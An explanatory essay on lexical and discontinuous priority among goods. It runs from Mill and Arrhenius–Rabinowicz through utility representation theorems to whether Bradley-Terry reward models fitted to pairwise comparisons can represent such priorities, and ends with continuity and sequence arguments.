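# Detecting lexical or discontinuous priority among goods in pairwise comparison data

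## What does it mean that no amount of one good outweighs another?

One of the older claims in value theory is that some goods have priority over others, meaning that no amount of a lower good, such as mild comfort, outweighs a higher one, such as deep friendship. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill proposed a test based on the preferences of people who have experienced both of two pleasures. If all or almost all of them prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, it is the more desirable. If they would keep it even if it came with more discontent, and would not give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of", it is superior in quality, and quantity matters little in comparison.

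Each step of the test is a pairwise comparison, a choice between two options. A person might choose between some amount of friendship and one hour of comfort, then between the same friendship and ten hours, then a thousand. If no amount of comfort outweighs the friendship, the person will choose the friendship every time, however many hours are offered. Mill thought such comparisons were the only evidence available. He argued that even questions of quantity, such as which of two pains is sharper, can only be settled by asking people who have felt both, and by following the majority when they disagree.

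Mill qualified the test in two ways that matter when it is run on real choices. He limited the quantity of the lower pleasure to what the judges' nature is capable of, and a life of eighty years contains only about 700,000 hours. A judge who would need a million hours of comfort to make up for one hour of friendship would therefore pass the test, even though comfort does outweigh friendship for that judge, at a definite rate. Mill also discounted some choices of the lower pleasure. People who know both pleasures often pick the lower one under temptation, which he attributed to weakness of character. Others abandon the higher pleasures altogether, and he believed that they had already lost the capacity to enjoy them. Both surely happen, but if a defender of the claim may set aside any judge who picks comfort, the test becomes very hard to fail.

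### Amounts and bundles

Mill does not specify how much of the higher pleasure his judges refuse to give up. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) distinguish two answers in *Value Superiority*, both of which assume that more of either good is better than less. Friendship has *strong superiority* over comfort if any amount of friendship, however small, is better than any amount of comfort. One hour with a close friend would then be better than a century of comfort. Friendship has *weak superiority* if some amount of it is better than any amount of comfort. For example, a thousand hours of friendship might be better than any amount of comfort, even though a single hour is worse than two weeks of comfort.

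Strong superiority entails weak superiority. A weakly superior good can also yield a strongly superior one if enough of it is treated as a single, indivisible good. For example, if a thousand hours of friendship are better than any amount of comfort, then a thousand-hour friendship, treated this way, is strongly superior to an hour of comfort. Which of the two relations a set of choices could reveal therefore depends partly on the size of the options. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that an hour of comfort may be better than an hour of friendship even though friendship is weakly superior to comfort, because weak superiority concerns only what happens when there is enough friendship. Even a long record of choosing small amounts of comfort over small amounts of friendship is therefore no evidence against weak superiority.

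Both definitions compare an amount of friendship alone with an amount of comfort alone. Most real options contain some of each, so comparing them requires a rule for ranking bundles. A *lexicographic order* ranks bundles by the higher good and uses the lower good only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. If we write a bundle as (hours of friendship, hours of comfort), then (2, 0) beats (1, 1,000,000) because it has more friendship, and (1, 5) beats (1, 4) because the friendship is equal and it has more comfort. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) applies the same ordering to bad things, so that two instances of a grave evil with four of a minor one are worse than one instance of the grave evil with five of the minor one.

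Using a pair of numbers avoids a problem that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out with saying that friendship has infinite value. If one hour of friendship is worth infinitely much, it is hard to see how two hours could be worth more, yet two hours are plainly better than one.

A lexicographic order entails strong superiority, but strong superiority does not entail a lexicographic order. Some figures that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use for another purpose show the difference. Take the hour as the smallest unit. Let the first hour of friendship be worth 5 and the first hour of comfort 2, and let each further hour of either good be worth half as much as the hour before it. Any number of hours of comfort is then worth less than 4 in total (2 + 1 + ½ + …), so one hour of friendship is better than any amount of comfort, which makes friendship strongly superior. Now suppose that a bundle is worth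 the sum of its parts. Three hours of friendship alone are worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 8.75, while two hours of friendship with two hours of comfort are worth 7.5 + 3 = 10.5. The second bundle is better, although a lexicographic order that puts friendship first would rank it lower.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a condition on changes that closes the gap. They state it for attributes, the respects in which an option can be better or worse. One attribute is superior to another, relative to a given starting point, if any improvement in the first is better than any change in the second. In the example just given, the condition fails for someone who already has two hours of friendship. If it holds from every starting point, and more comfort is better when friendship is equal, the result is the lexicographic order.

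All of these claims deny the *Archimedean property*, which holds when, for any amount of one good, some amount of the other is at least as good. The name comes from arithmetic, where enough copies of any positive number add up to at least as much as any other number. Goods ordinarily seem to behave this way. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a traveller who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but whose preference will presumably flip if enough days are added to the Copenhagen trip. Weak superiority is the claim that, for some pair of goods, some amount of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower one. *Discontinuous priority* is a convenient name for the whole family of claims, from weak superiority up to the lexicographic order.

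Denying the Archimedean property amounts to weak superiority only for a judge who can rank every pair of options. A judge who cannot rank some pairs might find that no amount of comfort beats a thousand hours of friendship, and also that the thousand hours do not beat every amount of comfort. A survey that forces a choice will record a preference between such pairs even though the judge has none.

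The view has long had defenders. Francis Hutcheson, who finished his treatise in 1738, held that a short exercise of virtue is "of incomparably greater value than the most lasting sensual pleasure", which reads like strong superiority. Roger Crisp, in a chapter of Varouxakis and Philp's *Happiness and Utility* (2019), finds a division between higher and lower pleasures in both Hutcheson and, before him, the Earl of Shaftesbury. Mill applied the idea to pleasures themselves, which kept it consistent with his theory that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends. In the 1980s, James Griffin claimed only that enough of some goods outranks any amount of others. His example compared fifty years of life at a very high level with any number of years barely worth living.

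W. D. Ross thought it likely that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue", but he changed his mind about why. In 1930 he put the two goods on one scale, with virtue beginning at a point above any that pleasure reaches. By 1939, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to William David Ross*, he had decided that they are good in different senses and share no scale. The earlier view, with one scale and a ceiling on pleasure, resembles the halving figures above, while the later one is closer in spirit to a lexicographic order. In *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross’s Theories of the Right and the Good*, Skelton (2024) finds Ross's priority implausible and suggests that a ceiling would have served one of his purposes. Ross feared that if pleasure and virtue were commensurable, a sufficiently intense pleasure in cruelty would have to count as good on the whole.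 Following Thomas Hurka, Skelton replies that Ross could resist that conclusion without ranking virtue above all pleasure if each extra unit of intensity adds less value than the last.

### From judges to data

People who compare options for a data set play a modern version of the role Mill gave to competent judges. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the usual form of such data, in which each record holds a context, the option that won and the option that lost. Researchers like this format because people find it far easier to pick the better of two options than to give each a calibrated score.

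Arrhenius and Rabinowicz observe that ranking experiences by how pleasant they are may have the Archimedean property even if ranking them by how good they are does not. Enough hours of comfort might add up to more pleasure than a friendship and still do less for a person's life. Judges asked "which is more pleasant?" and judges asked "which is better?" could therefore differ on whether one good has priority, even if nobody has made a mistake.

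The standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after a paper of 1952 by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every option a single real number, its *score*, and derives the probability of each choice from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of A and B, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose an afternoon with a friend scores 3 and an afternoon on a soft sofa scores 1. The gap is 2, and 1/(1 + exp(−2)) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that judges will choose the friend about 88% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 5 gives a little over 99%. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. The Bradley-Terry model is simpler in this form, because the log-odds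 equal the gap. The odds for the friend are about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Gaps also add up, so if A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 3. The model then predicts that A will beat C about 95% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. To fit the model, a researcher finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Pukdee and colleagues stress that the choices may not have come from scores of this kind.

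AI developers fit *reward models* in this way, using people's comparisons to train a model that scores each of a language model's outputs. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

The philosophers define priority in terms of one thing being better than another, whereas the Bradley-Terry model describes how often judges prefer one option to another. Mill's majority rule connects the two. If "better" means that judges prefer an option more often than not, then the better option in this model is the one with the higher score, however small the margin. Whether one finite score per option is enough to express a priority depends on the kind of priority.

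### What else could produce the same choices

If judges choose friendship over comfort in every comparison in a data set, they may be giving friendship priority, but their choices may also have other explanations.

The judges may be making a *steep trade-off*, with a finite but very large *exchange rate*, the amount of comfort that just balances one unit of friendship. Suppose that it takes 10,000 hours of comfort to balance one hour of friendship. The first *reversal*, a comparison in which the option with more of the lower good beats the option with the higher good, then comes only after more than a year of unbroken comfort. If the longest spell of comfort in the data is a month, friendship wins every comparison, even though the Archimedean property still holds and the judges give friendship no priority of any kind.

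Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote Jonathan Riley, who thought that someone who values only pleasure must choose between a finite rate of this sort, such as ten units of the lower pleasure to one of the higher, and an infinite difference between them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that he overlooked *saturating value*, which rises with every added unit but never passes a fixed limit. The halving figures describe this kind of value. In them, friendship outweighs any amount of comfort, whether a month or a million years, though neither has infinite value.

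The kind of superiority depends on where the limit lies. If the first hour of comfort is worth 3 instead of 2, the total value of comfort approaches a limit of 6. Three hours of comfort (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25) then outweigh one hour of friendship at 5, but no amount of comfort outweighs two hours of friendship at 7.5. Friendship is no longer strongly superior to comfort, only weakly superior. Saturating value can therefore produce a discontinuous priority between amounts, while bundles still trade off in the ordinary way. Knutsson is willing to call this lexicality, though he expects that Rabinowicz, among others, would object to the word.

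The remaining possibility is that the judges follow a lexicographic order. They would give up any quantity of comfort for one more minute of friendship, whether they had already spent no time with friends or ten thousand hours. Comfort would decide a choice only when both options contained exactly the same amount of friendship, which will hardly ever happen if one measures friendship finely enough.

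## Can a Bradley-Terry score represent such a priority?

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same scores to represent the order of a judge's preferences and how reliably the judge picks the preferred option. The order depends only on the ranking of the scores, while the reliability also depends on the gaps between them. Economists usually study the order on its own. For example, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, treat a preference relation as a person's ranking of the options, with no information about how strongly she feels.

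### One good at a time

Suppose every option is an amount of friendship alone or an amount of comfort alone. Let k hours of comfort score k/(k+1), and let h hours of friendship score 1 + h. One hour of comfort scores 0.5, nine hours score 0.9, and a million hours score 0.999999. The comfort score rises with every hour but never reaches 1. Six minutes of friendship score 1.1, more than any amount of comfort can score. These scores make friendship strongly superior to comfort, yet every score is finite, and a small change in either amount changes the score only a little.

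Weak superiority is just as easy to represent. If h hours of friendship score h/1,000 instead, a thousand hours score 1, which is higher than any amount of comfort, while a single hour scores 0.001, which is lower than an hour of comfort.

In both cases, the priority requires the scores for comfort to have a ceiling below the score of some amount of friendship, as in the halving figures. The scores can rise without limit even if each extra hour of comfort adds less than the one before. For example, if k hours of comfort scored the natural logarithm of 1 + k, comfort would outscore an amount of friendship with a score of 10 after about 22,000 hours.

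Under strong superiority, the formula for comfort gives no comfort a score of 0, and the formula for friendship gives no friendship a score of 1, but these are the same option and should have the same score. The formula for friendship can therefore apply only to positive amounts, and the score has to jump from 0 to just above 1 with the first instant of friendship. Any score for strong superiority has such a jump if amounts of friendship can be arbitrarily small, but a score for weak superiority does not need one.

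### Bundles that come in steps

A lexicographic order over bundles asks more of a score, because the higher good must decide every comparison in which it differs. The simplest candidate is a weighted sum, which multiplies the amount of each good by a weight and adds up the results. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, give the exact condition under which a weighted sum produces a lexicographic order over goods with finitely many levels. (They also developed an algorithm for finding such orders in data and tried it on people's preferences among laptops.) For every good, the following must hold:

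weight × smallest step > sum, over all lower goods, of weight × full range

The smallest step between two neighbouring levels of a good must outweigh the full ranges, from highest to lowest level, of all the lower goods together.

Suppose friendship, music and comfort have priority in that order, and each has levels 0, 1 and 2. The weights 9, 3 and 1 satisfy the condition. One more step of friendship adds 9, and a bundle can lose at most 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 on music and comfort. One more step of music adds 3, and a bundle can lose at most 2 on comfort. The 27 possible bundles receive the scores 0 to 26, one each, in lexicographic order. This is counting in base three, with friendship as the first digit. Kohli had already observed that every number system has this structure, including hours, minutes and seconds, in which one more hour outweighs any number of minutes and seconds that the clock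 can show.

The condition is sufficient because two bundles that first differ on some good are at least one step apart on it, and the lower goods cannot make up the difference. It is also necessary. For example, of two bundles with equal friendship, one could be the smallest step ahead on music but have the lowest level of comfort, while the other has the highest. The lexicographic order ranks the first bundle higher, but if the condition fails for music, the weighted sum does not.

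Many sets of weights satisfy the condition. Weights of 100, 10 and 1, for example, produce the same ranking as 9, 3 and 1. The numbers assigned to the levels can also be chosen largely freely. If the levels were 0, 10 and 99 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the smallest step would be 10 and the full range 99, so each weight would have to be more than 9.9 times the sum of the weights below it. Kohli and Jedidi therefore warn against treating the weights of a lexicographic score as measures of each good's worth.

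The lower good need not have a highest level if its contribution to the score has a ceiling. If friendship comes in whole hours, a bundle with h hours of friendship and k units of comfort can score h + k/(k+1). Then (2, 0) scores 2, while (1, 1,000,000) scores about 1.999999 and loses, as the lexicographic order requires. Each hour of friendship adds 1, and comfort always adds less than 1. The halving figures were not lexicographic because their later hours of friendship added too little. Kohli and Jedidi describe a similar score whose whole-number part represents the higher good and whose fractional part represents the lower one. In *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, Zheng instead uses x + arctan(y)/π, which also allows negative amounts of the lower good.

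Zheng also proves that when every good has infinitely many levels, a lexicographic order has a score if and only if each good except the lowest has *countably* many, meaning that its levels can be written out in a list, even an endless one. The whole numbers and the fractions are both countable, so a score exists when friendship is measured in fractions of an hour. One can be built by listing the fractions between 0 and 1 in any order and assigning ½ to the first, ¼ to the second, ⅛ to the third and so on. The score of a bundle is the sum of the numbers assigned to all smaller amounts of friendship, plus a part of the number assigned to its own amount, and that part grows with comfort. (Zheng's formula instead adds up the numbers of the fractions that come earlier on the list, which is a mistake because it would rank bundles by their place on the list.) This score jumps at every fraction,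 so every stretch of friendship, however short, contains jumps.

### When both amounts vary continuously

If friendship and comfort can each take any real value, no score reproduces the lexicographic order. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954, as Mandler (2020) recounts in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*.

Suppose such a score exists, and let s(h, k) be the score of h hours of friendship with k hours of comfort. Comfort breaks ties, so for any h, s(h, 1) is higher than s(h, 0), and an interval lies between them. If h′ is larger than h, every bundle with h′ hours of friendship beats every bundle with h hours, so s(h′, 0) is higher than s(h, 1). The interval for h′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for h. Each amount of friendship thus has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap.

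Every interval on the number line contains a fraction, so we can choose one from each. Since the intervals do not overlap, each amount of friendship gets a different fraction. But we can list all the fractions, and Georg Cantor showed that no list can contain all the real numbers. There are therefore too few fractions for every amount of friendship to have its own, so the score cannot exist.

Kohli and Jedidi's intuition for the result is that a lexicographic judge is never indifferent between two different bundles, so there are no indifference curves, the lines of equally good bundles that go with a score over several goods. Mandler's work shows that this cannot be the whole explanation, because some rankings without any indifference do have scores. In an example that goes back to Cantor, the score for amounts between 0 and 1 takes digits alternately from the two goods, so 0.52 of friendship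 with 0.38 of comfort scores 0.5328. No two bundles have the same score. A judge with this ranking looks first at tenths of friendship, then at tenths of comfort, then at hundredths of friendship, and so on.

A ranking has a score if and only if there is a countable set of benchmark options such that, whenever one option beats another, some benchmark lies between them or is one of the two. Mandler traces this condition to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu. In a lexicographic order, a benchmark for (h, 1) and (h, 0) must contain exactly h hours of friendship. Every real number h would therefore need its own benchmark, and a countable set has too few.

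Debreu's result does not rule out a score for weaker forms of priority. Suppose the score is h + k/(k+1) for all real h. One hour of friendship alone still beats any amount of comfort alone, so friendship is weakly superior. The order is no longer lexicographic, because (1.1, 0) scores 1.1 and ranks below (1, 1), which scores 1.5.

A full lexicographic order over real amounts needs more than one number per option. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem about rankings of lotteries, which offer each outcome with some probability. If one drops the continuity assumption of expected utility theory and keeps the others, each lottery has a list of expected utilities instead of a single one, and comparing the lists lexicographically recovers the ranking. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) note in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* that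 two scores cannot represent a lexicographic order over three real amounts, just as one score cannot represent a lexicographic order over two.

### Beyond the range of the data

Researchers record amounts in steps, so Debreu's theorem rarely matters for an actual data set. Kohli and Jedidi point out that buyers do not distinguish prices below the smallest unit of currency, and that nobody can measure weight or acceleration with infinite precision. A score can always represent a lexicographic order over the bundles in a data set, but problems arise when someone applies that score to amounts outside the data.

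Suppose the data contain whole hours of friendship and between 0 and 100 hours of comfort. Weights of 101 per hour of friendship and 1 per hour of comfort satisfy Kohli and Jedidi's condition, because 101 is more than 100, and the weighted sum ranks every bundle in the data lexicographically. But 150 hours of comfort score 150 and one hour of friendship scores 101, so the model predicts a preference for the comfort. Dividing friendship more finely also breaks the order. Half an hour of friendship scores 50.5, which is less than the score for 51 hours of comfort, even though 51 hours is well inside the range of the data.

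A weight of 1,001 would move the first reversal beyond 1,000 hours but would not remove it. Any linear score with positive weights has a finite exchange rate, here 101 hours of comfort to one of friendship, so it describes a trade-off even when one weight is much larger than the other.

Hüyük and colleagues studied liver transplant decisions in the United States. They compared patients on need, based on how long a patient would likely survive without a transplant, and on benefit, the extra days of life a transplant would bring. A single linear reward gave need a weight of 0.0137 and benefit a weight of 0.0086, so a one-day difference in need balanced about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. When they fitted two rewards in lexicographic order to the same decisions, no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days, a result that the linear reward could not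 have produced from any data.

Most reward models for language models are not linear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical one as a transformer, the kind of neural network that language models run on, with an extra output that produces a single number. This number is usually computed from the network's representation of the last token, the final fragment of the text. The input is always a finite text in a finite alphabet. Such texts are countable, because one could list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Debreu's theorem therefore does not apply to them.

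Any complete and consistent ranking of a countable set, including a lexicographic one, can be represented by scores. The options can be scored one at a time, starting with 0 for the first. An option that is better than all those already scored gets one more than the highest score, and an option that is worse than all of them gets one less than the lowest. An option that ties with another gets the same score. An option that falls between two neighbours gets the number halfway between their scores, which is always possible because there is another number between any two different numbers.

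A working reward model can produce only a limited number of different scores, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, while a lexicographic order over 0 to 999 whole hours of each of two goods needs a million different scores.

Training may also fail to find a suitable score where one exists. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models on preferences, lists a relevant source of error in the standard method: a reward model learns from finite data and must then score responses unlike those it has seen. If no text in the training data offers more than 100 hours of comfort, then the scores 101h + k and h + k/(k+1) produce the same order for whole hours of friendship h and hours of comfort k. The order alone does not determine which score the reward model will resemble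 at 150 hours of comfort.

### Certain choices and finite scores

Bradley-Terry scores also cannot represent certainty, even with two options, because the formula gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for every finite gap between scores. With a gap of 10, the lower-scoring option wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and with a gap of 20 about once in 485 million. The model can therefore approximate a judge who would never choose comfort over friendship as closely as one likes, but it cannot represent that judge exactly. Hüyük and colleagues write the formula with an extra factor that multiplies every gap. When the factor is zero, all choices are coin flips, and they become certain only as it grows without limit. If friendship always wins in the data, fitting the model keeps widening the gap between the scores and never reaches a finite best estimate.

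Under Mill's majority rule, a good can have priority without being chosen every time. If k hours of comfort score k/(k+1) and h hours of friendship score 5 + h, friendship always scores more than 4 points higher, so it is chosen over any amount of comfort more than 98% of the time.

For friendship to keep its priority, comfort's score must stay below a ceiling, so the gaps between large amounts of comfort shrink towards zero. Under these scores, two thousand hours of comfort lead one thousand by only 0.0005, and the model predicts that judges will choose the larger amount 50.01% of the time. Multiplying the scores by a constant widens the gaps, but they still shrink towards zero as the amounts grow. If every doubling of comfort added at least 1 to its score, enough doublings would raise it above the score of any given amount of friendship. Bradley-Terry scores therefore cannot describe judges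 who give friendship priority and also prefer twice as much comfort with the same reliability at every scale, although such preferences are consistent.

A similar argument applies to small differences in friendship. If friendship is measured in fractions of an hour, a score can represent a lexicographic order, as Zheng showed. But we can pick any number of levels between no friendship and one hour, so if each level beat the one below by some fixed gap in score, the gap between no friendship and one hour would be infinite. Many comparisons with a small difference in friendship must therefore be close to coin flips, even for a judge who in principle always favours the option with more friendship.

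One might suspect that these limits come from the particular formula. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed another in 1927, which Pukdee and colleagues list among the classical models of paired comparison. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) likewise presents it next to the Bradley-Terry model, as a standard way to turn numerical rewards into preferences. In Thurstone's model, the judge perceives each score with a random error from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and chooses whichever option seems better:

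P(A beats B) = Φ((sA − sB)/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The normal distribution is unbounded, so a large enough error can overturn any gap, and every probability is again strictly between 0 and 1. With a gap of five standard deviations, the lower-scored option wins about once in 3.5 million comparisons under Thurstone's model and about once in 8,700 under Bradley-Terry.

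The Bradley-Terry model also follows from assuming that the difference between errors has a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly derives the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models as a special case of a broader probabilistic model, under particular assumptions about the distributions.

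Other assumptions about the errors allow certainty. Suppose the difference between the two errors is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The probability that A beats B is then (1 + gap)/2 for gaps between −1 and 1, and A always wins when the gap is above 1. If friendship has a score of 2 + h and comfort has a score of k/(k+1), every amount of friendship leads every amount of comfort by more than 1 and always wins. Choices between amounts of comfort remain uncertain. For example, three hours against one gives a gap of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the larger amount wins 62.5% of the time. If the errors are bounded, a single finite score per option can therefore represent certainty about one kind of choice and doubt about another. The drawback is that the model leaves no room for mistakes in the certain choices. If a judge misreads one question and picks comfort over friendship, these scores have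 a likelihood of zero, regardless of the rest of the data.

### What a wide gap means

If a fit gives friendship a very large lead over comfort, the lead reflects how consistently judges chose friendship, not how much more it is worth. Suppose people choose between an afternoon with a friend and the same afternoon plus a biscuit. If 99% take the biscuit, the gap in scores is about 4.6, although the biscuit adds very little to the afternoon. If the choice is instead between the afternoon with the friend and an evening at a concert, people may split evenly, which gives a gap of zero, even if each of them would give up a great deal for the option they chose.

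The two results are hard to combine in one set of scores. If the friend and the concert have equal scores, and the biscuit adds 4.6, then 99% of people should choose the friend with the biscuit over the concert. But a biscuit changes hardly anyone's choice between a friend and a concert. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), log-odds have an exact Bradley-Terry score if and only if they add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here they add up to about 4.6 around the loop from friend with biscuit to friend, to concert, and back to friend with biscuit.

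A judge with a simple lexicographic rule can fail the same condition. Suppose a judge always means to choose the option with more friendship but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. The log-odds of choosing the larger amount are then about 2.9 for three hours against two, for two against one, and for three against one. Given the first two values, a Bradley-Terry model would predict log-odds of 5.9 for three against one, which is a 99.7% chance of choosing three hours instead of 95%. Scores can represent the judge's order but not these probabilities, because the judge is equally reliable however far apart the options are, and the model makes reliability depend on that distance.

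*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a larger difference in value does mean a more intense preference. It argues that when a judge's values for several criteria add up to a total, differences between totals are meaningful, as differences in temperature are. But the scale gets this property from trade-offs between the criteria, and whether the judge makes any trade-offs is the question in dispute. For a lexicographic judge, weights of 9, 3 and 1 describe the ranking no better than 100, 10 and 1, so the differences between scores have no fixed size. A wide gap in scores therefore cannot show that friendship has priority unless one has already established what gaps measure.

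Other influences can widen or narrow a gap. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models choices as depending on a judge's considered view, attention, and defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Comparisons cannot separate these influences without further assumptions. If attention multiplies the difference in value, a gap of 4 might reflect a difference of 4 under full attention or 8 under half attention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, advises checking a reward model against new comparisons and its practical results, and not treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

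Pooling judges adds a further ambiguity. If friendship beats comfort 90% of the time, the gap between their scores is about 2.2, whether every judge picks friendship nine times in ten or nine judges in ten always pick it and the tenth always picks comfort. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise choices from a mixed group do not identify the preferences of each type of judge, and that recovering them takes rankings of three or more options. A modest gap can thus come from a group in which most members would never give up friendship for any amount of comfort.

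## Do continuity arguments rule such a priority out?

The best-known objection to discontinuous priority uses a series of goods between the higher good and the lower one. Between deep friendship and mild comfort, for example, we can place a slightly less close friendship, later the company of friendly colleagues, and so on down to an hour on a soft sofa. Each good is only slightly worse than the one before, and it seems that quantity can always make up for a slight loss of quality. If so, some amount of the second good outweighs the deep friendship, some larger amount of the third outweighs that amount of the second, and after enough steps some amount of mild comfort outweighs the friendship. Philosophers call this a *sequence argument*, also known as a continuum or spectrum argument.

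A much-discussed version concerns pain. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017) describes a spectrum from A to Z in which each pain lasts twice as long as the one before and is slightly less intense. A is excruciating torture, perhaps the worst imaginable. Z is about 34 million (2²⁵) years of something like a hangnail or a fading mosquito bite. Each pain seems worse overall than the one before, so the hangnail should be worse than the torture.

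The argument relies on *transitivity*, the principle that anything better than a given option is also better than everything worse than that option. The philosopher Larry Temkin doubts this principle, and his *Rethinking the Good* (2014) presents spectrum arguments as a challenge to it. Most of the writers discussed below keep transitivity and ask which other assumptions could be rejected instead.

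The chain must also reach its end in a finite number of steps. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that an early version of the argument, by Stuart Rachels and Temkin, assumed this, and they compared it to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If the intensities of pain run 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, each is lower than the last but none falls below 50. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* treats this as a technical flaw that can be fixed without making the argument less plausible. A finite chain that runs from torture to a hangnail does not have this flaw.

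### What a small step has to mean

The claim that quantity makes up for quality is ambiguous. It could mean that enough hours of each good outweigh a single hour of the good before it, so that no good in the chain is strongly superior to the next. It could also mean that however much there is of one good, enough hours of the next outweigh it, so that no good is even weakly superior to the next. Vinding (2022) states the argument in this second, more demanding form, saying that for any duration of any suffering, a slightly milder suffering would be worse if it lasted long enough.

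The argument is valid in this form. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if a ranking is transitive and covers every pair of options, then any finite chain whose first good is weakly superior to its last contains a good that is weakly superior to the one after it.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a short proof in *On Millian Discontinuities*. Suppose a thousand hours of friendship are better than any amount of comfort. Then somewhere down the chain there must be a first good of which no amount matches those thousand hours, since comfort is such a good. Some amount of the good just before it does match them, so that amount is better than any amount of the good that follows. The earlier good is therefore weakly superior to the later one.

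A similar result holds for judges who cannot rank every pair. If no amount of comfort is better than a certain amount of friendship, then the same is true of at least one pair of neighbours in the chain.

Strong superiority, by contrast, can hold between the first and last objects in a finite chain of ever worse objects without holding between any object and the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that such a chain exists whenever one good is better than another and weakly superior to it, but not strongly superior. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, illustrates the result for bad things with a chain of four objects, and the illustration works equally well for good ones. Suppose three years of friendship are better than any amount of comfort, but a single year is not. The chain runs from a three-year friendship to a two-year friendship, a one-year friendship and an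 hour of comfort. Two friendships of two years contain more friendship than one of three years, three friendships of one year contain more than one of two years, and enough comfort matches the single year. At each step, enough of the next object is therefore at least as good as the one before it, yet no amount of comfort outweighs the three-year friendship.

Vinding offers this in reply to the claim that such views need a single step at which one unit outweighs any amount of its neighbour. His reply succeeds against that claim, but it does not remove every break. The last step of his chain, from a year of friendship to an hour of comfort, is large. If we fill the gap with intermediate goods, some of them must be weakly superior to their neighbours, because the year of friendship is weakly superior to the comfort.

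### Where the chain of trades fails

Jesper Ryberg argued that a discontinuity between the ends of a chain must set in somewhere along the way, and he took this as a reason to reject discontinuities. Rabinowicz replied in 2003 that strong superiority can hold between the ends without holding at any link. The halving figures used earlier for friendship and comfort come from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's illustration of this point, which places a third object between the two. Here that object is an hour with a friendly colleague, worth 3, compared with 5 for an hour with a close friend and 2 for an hour of comfort. If each further hour of a good is worth half the one before, the totals stay below 10 for the friend, 6 for the colleague and 4 for comfort.

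As before, one hour with the friend is better than any amount of comfort. But three hours with the colleague (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25) are better than one hour with the friend, and three hours of comfort (2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5) are better than one hour with the colleague. So no good is strongly superior to the next one down, but each is weakly superior to it. Two hours with the friend are worth 7.5, more than the colleague's limit of 6, and two hours with the colleague are worth 4.5, more than comfort's limit of 4.

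Nine hours of comfort are worth only 3.99, less than the hour with the friend. Swapping each of the three hours with the colleague for three hours of comfort does not show otherwise, because only the first swap is an improvement. The three hours with the colleague are worth 5.25. The first swap raises the combined value of the two goods to 8, the second lowers it to 6.94 and the third lowers it to 3.99. Three hours of comfort are worth more than an hour with the colleague to someone who has neither, but much less to someone who already has three or six hours of comfort.

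The example violates *independence*, which requires that replacing any part of a whole with something at least as good always gives a whole that is at least as good. If independence holds, each unit of a good can be swapped for enough units of the next, and the numbers needed at each link multiply. If two units of each good match one unit of the good before it, then after ten links it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 units to match one unit of the first good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use this reasoning to show that, under independence, strong superiority between the ends of a chain requires strong superiority between some pair of neighbouring goods.

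Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, proved that under independence every weakly superior good is also strongly superior. Suppose two weeks of comfort, or 336 hours, are at least as good as one hour of friendship. By independence, replacing one of two hours of friendship with 336 hours of comfort gives a result that is at least as good. Replacing the other hour in the same way shows that 672 hours of comfort are at least as good as two hours of friendship. After a thousand replacements, 336,000 hours of comfort, or about 38 years, are at least as good as a thousand hours of friendship. The same method works for any amount of friendship, so if enough comfort can outweigh one hour, enough comfort can outweigh any larger amount.

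Values that add up always satisfy independence, so this result applies to them. This is a problem for Griffin, who defended weak but not strong superiority and assumed that each unit of the lower good keeps its full value. In one of his examples, the appreciation of beauty might fade by degrees until only "kicks of kitsch" remain. If the kicks never lose value as they accumulate, Jensen's result implies that the faintest real appreciation of beauty outranks any number of them, which is a stronger claim than Griffin wanted to make.

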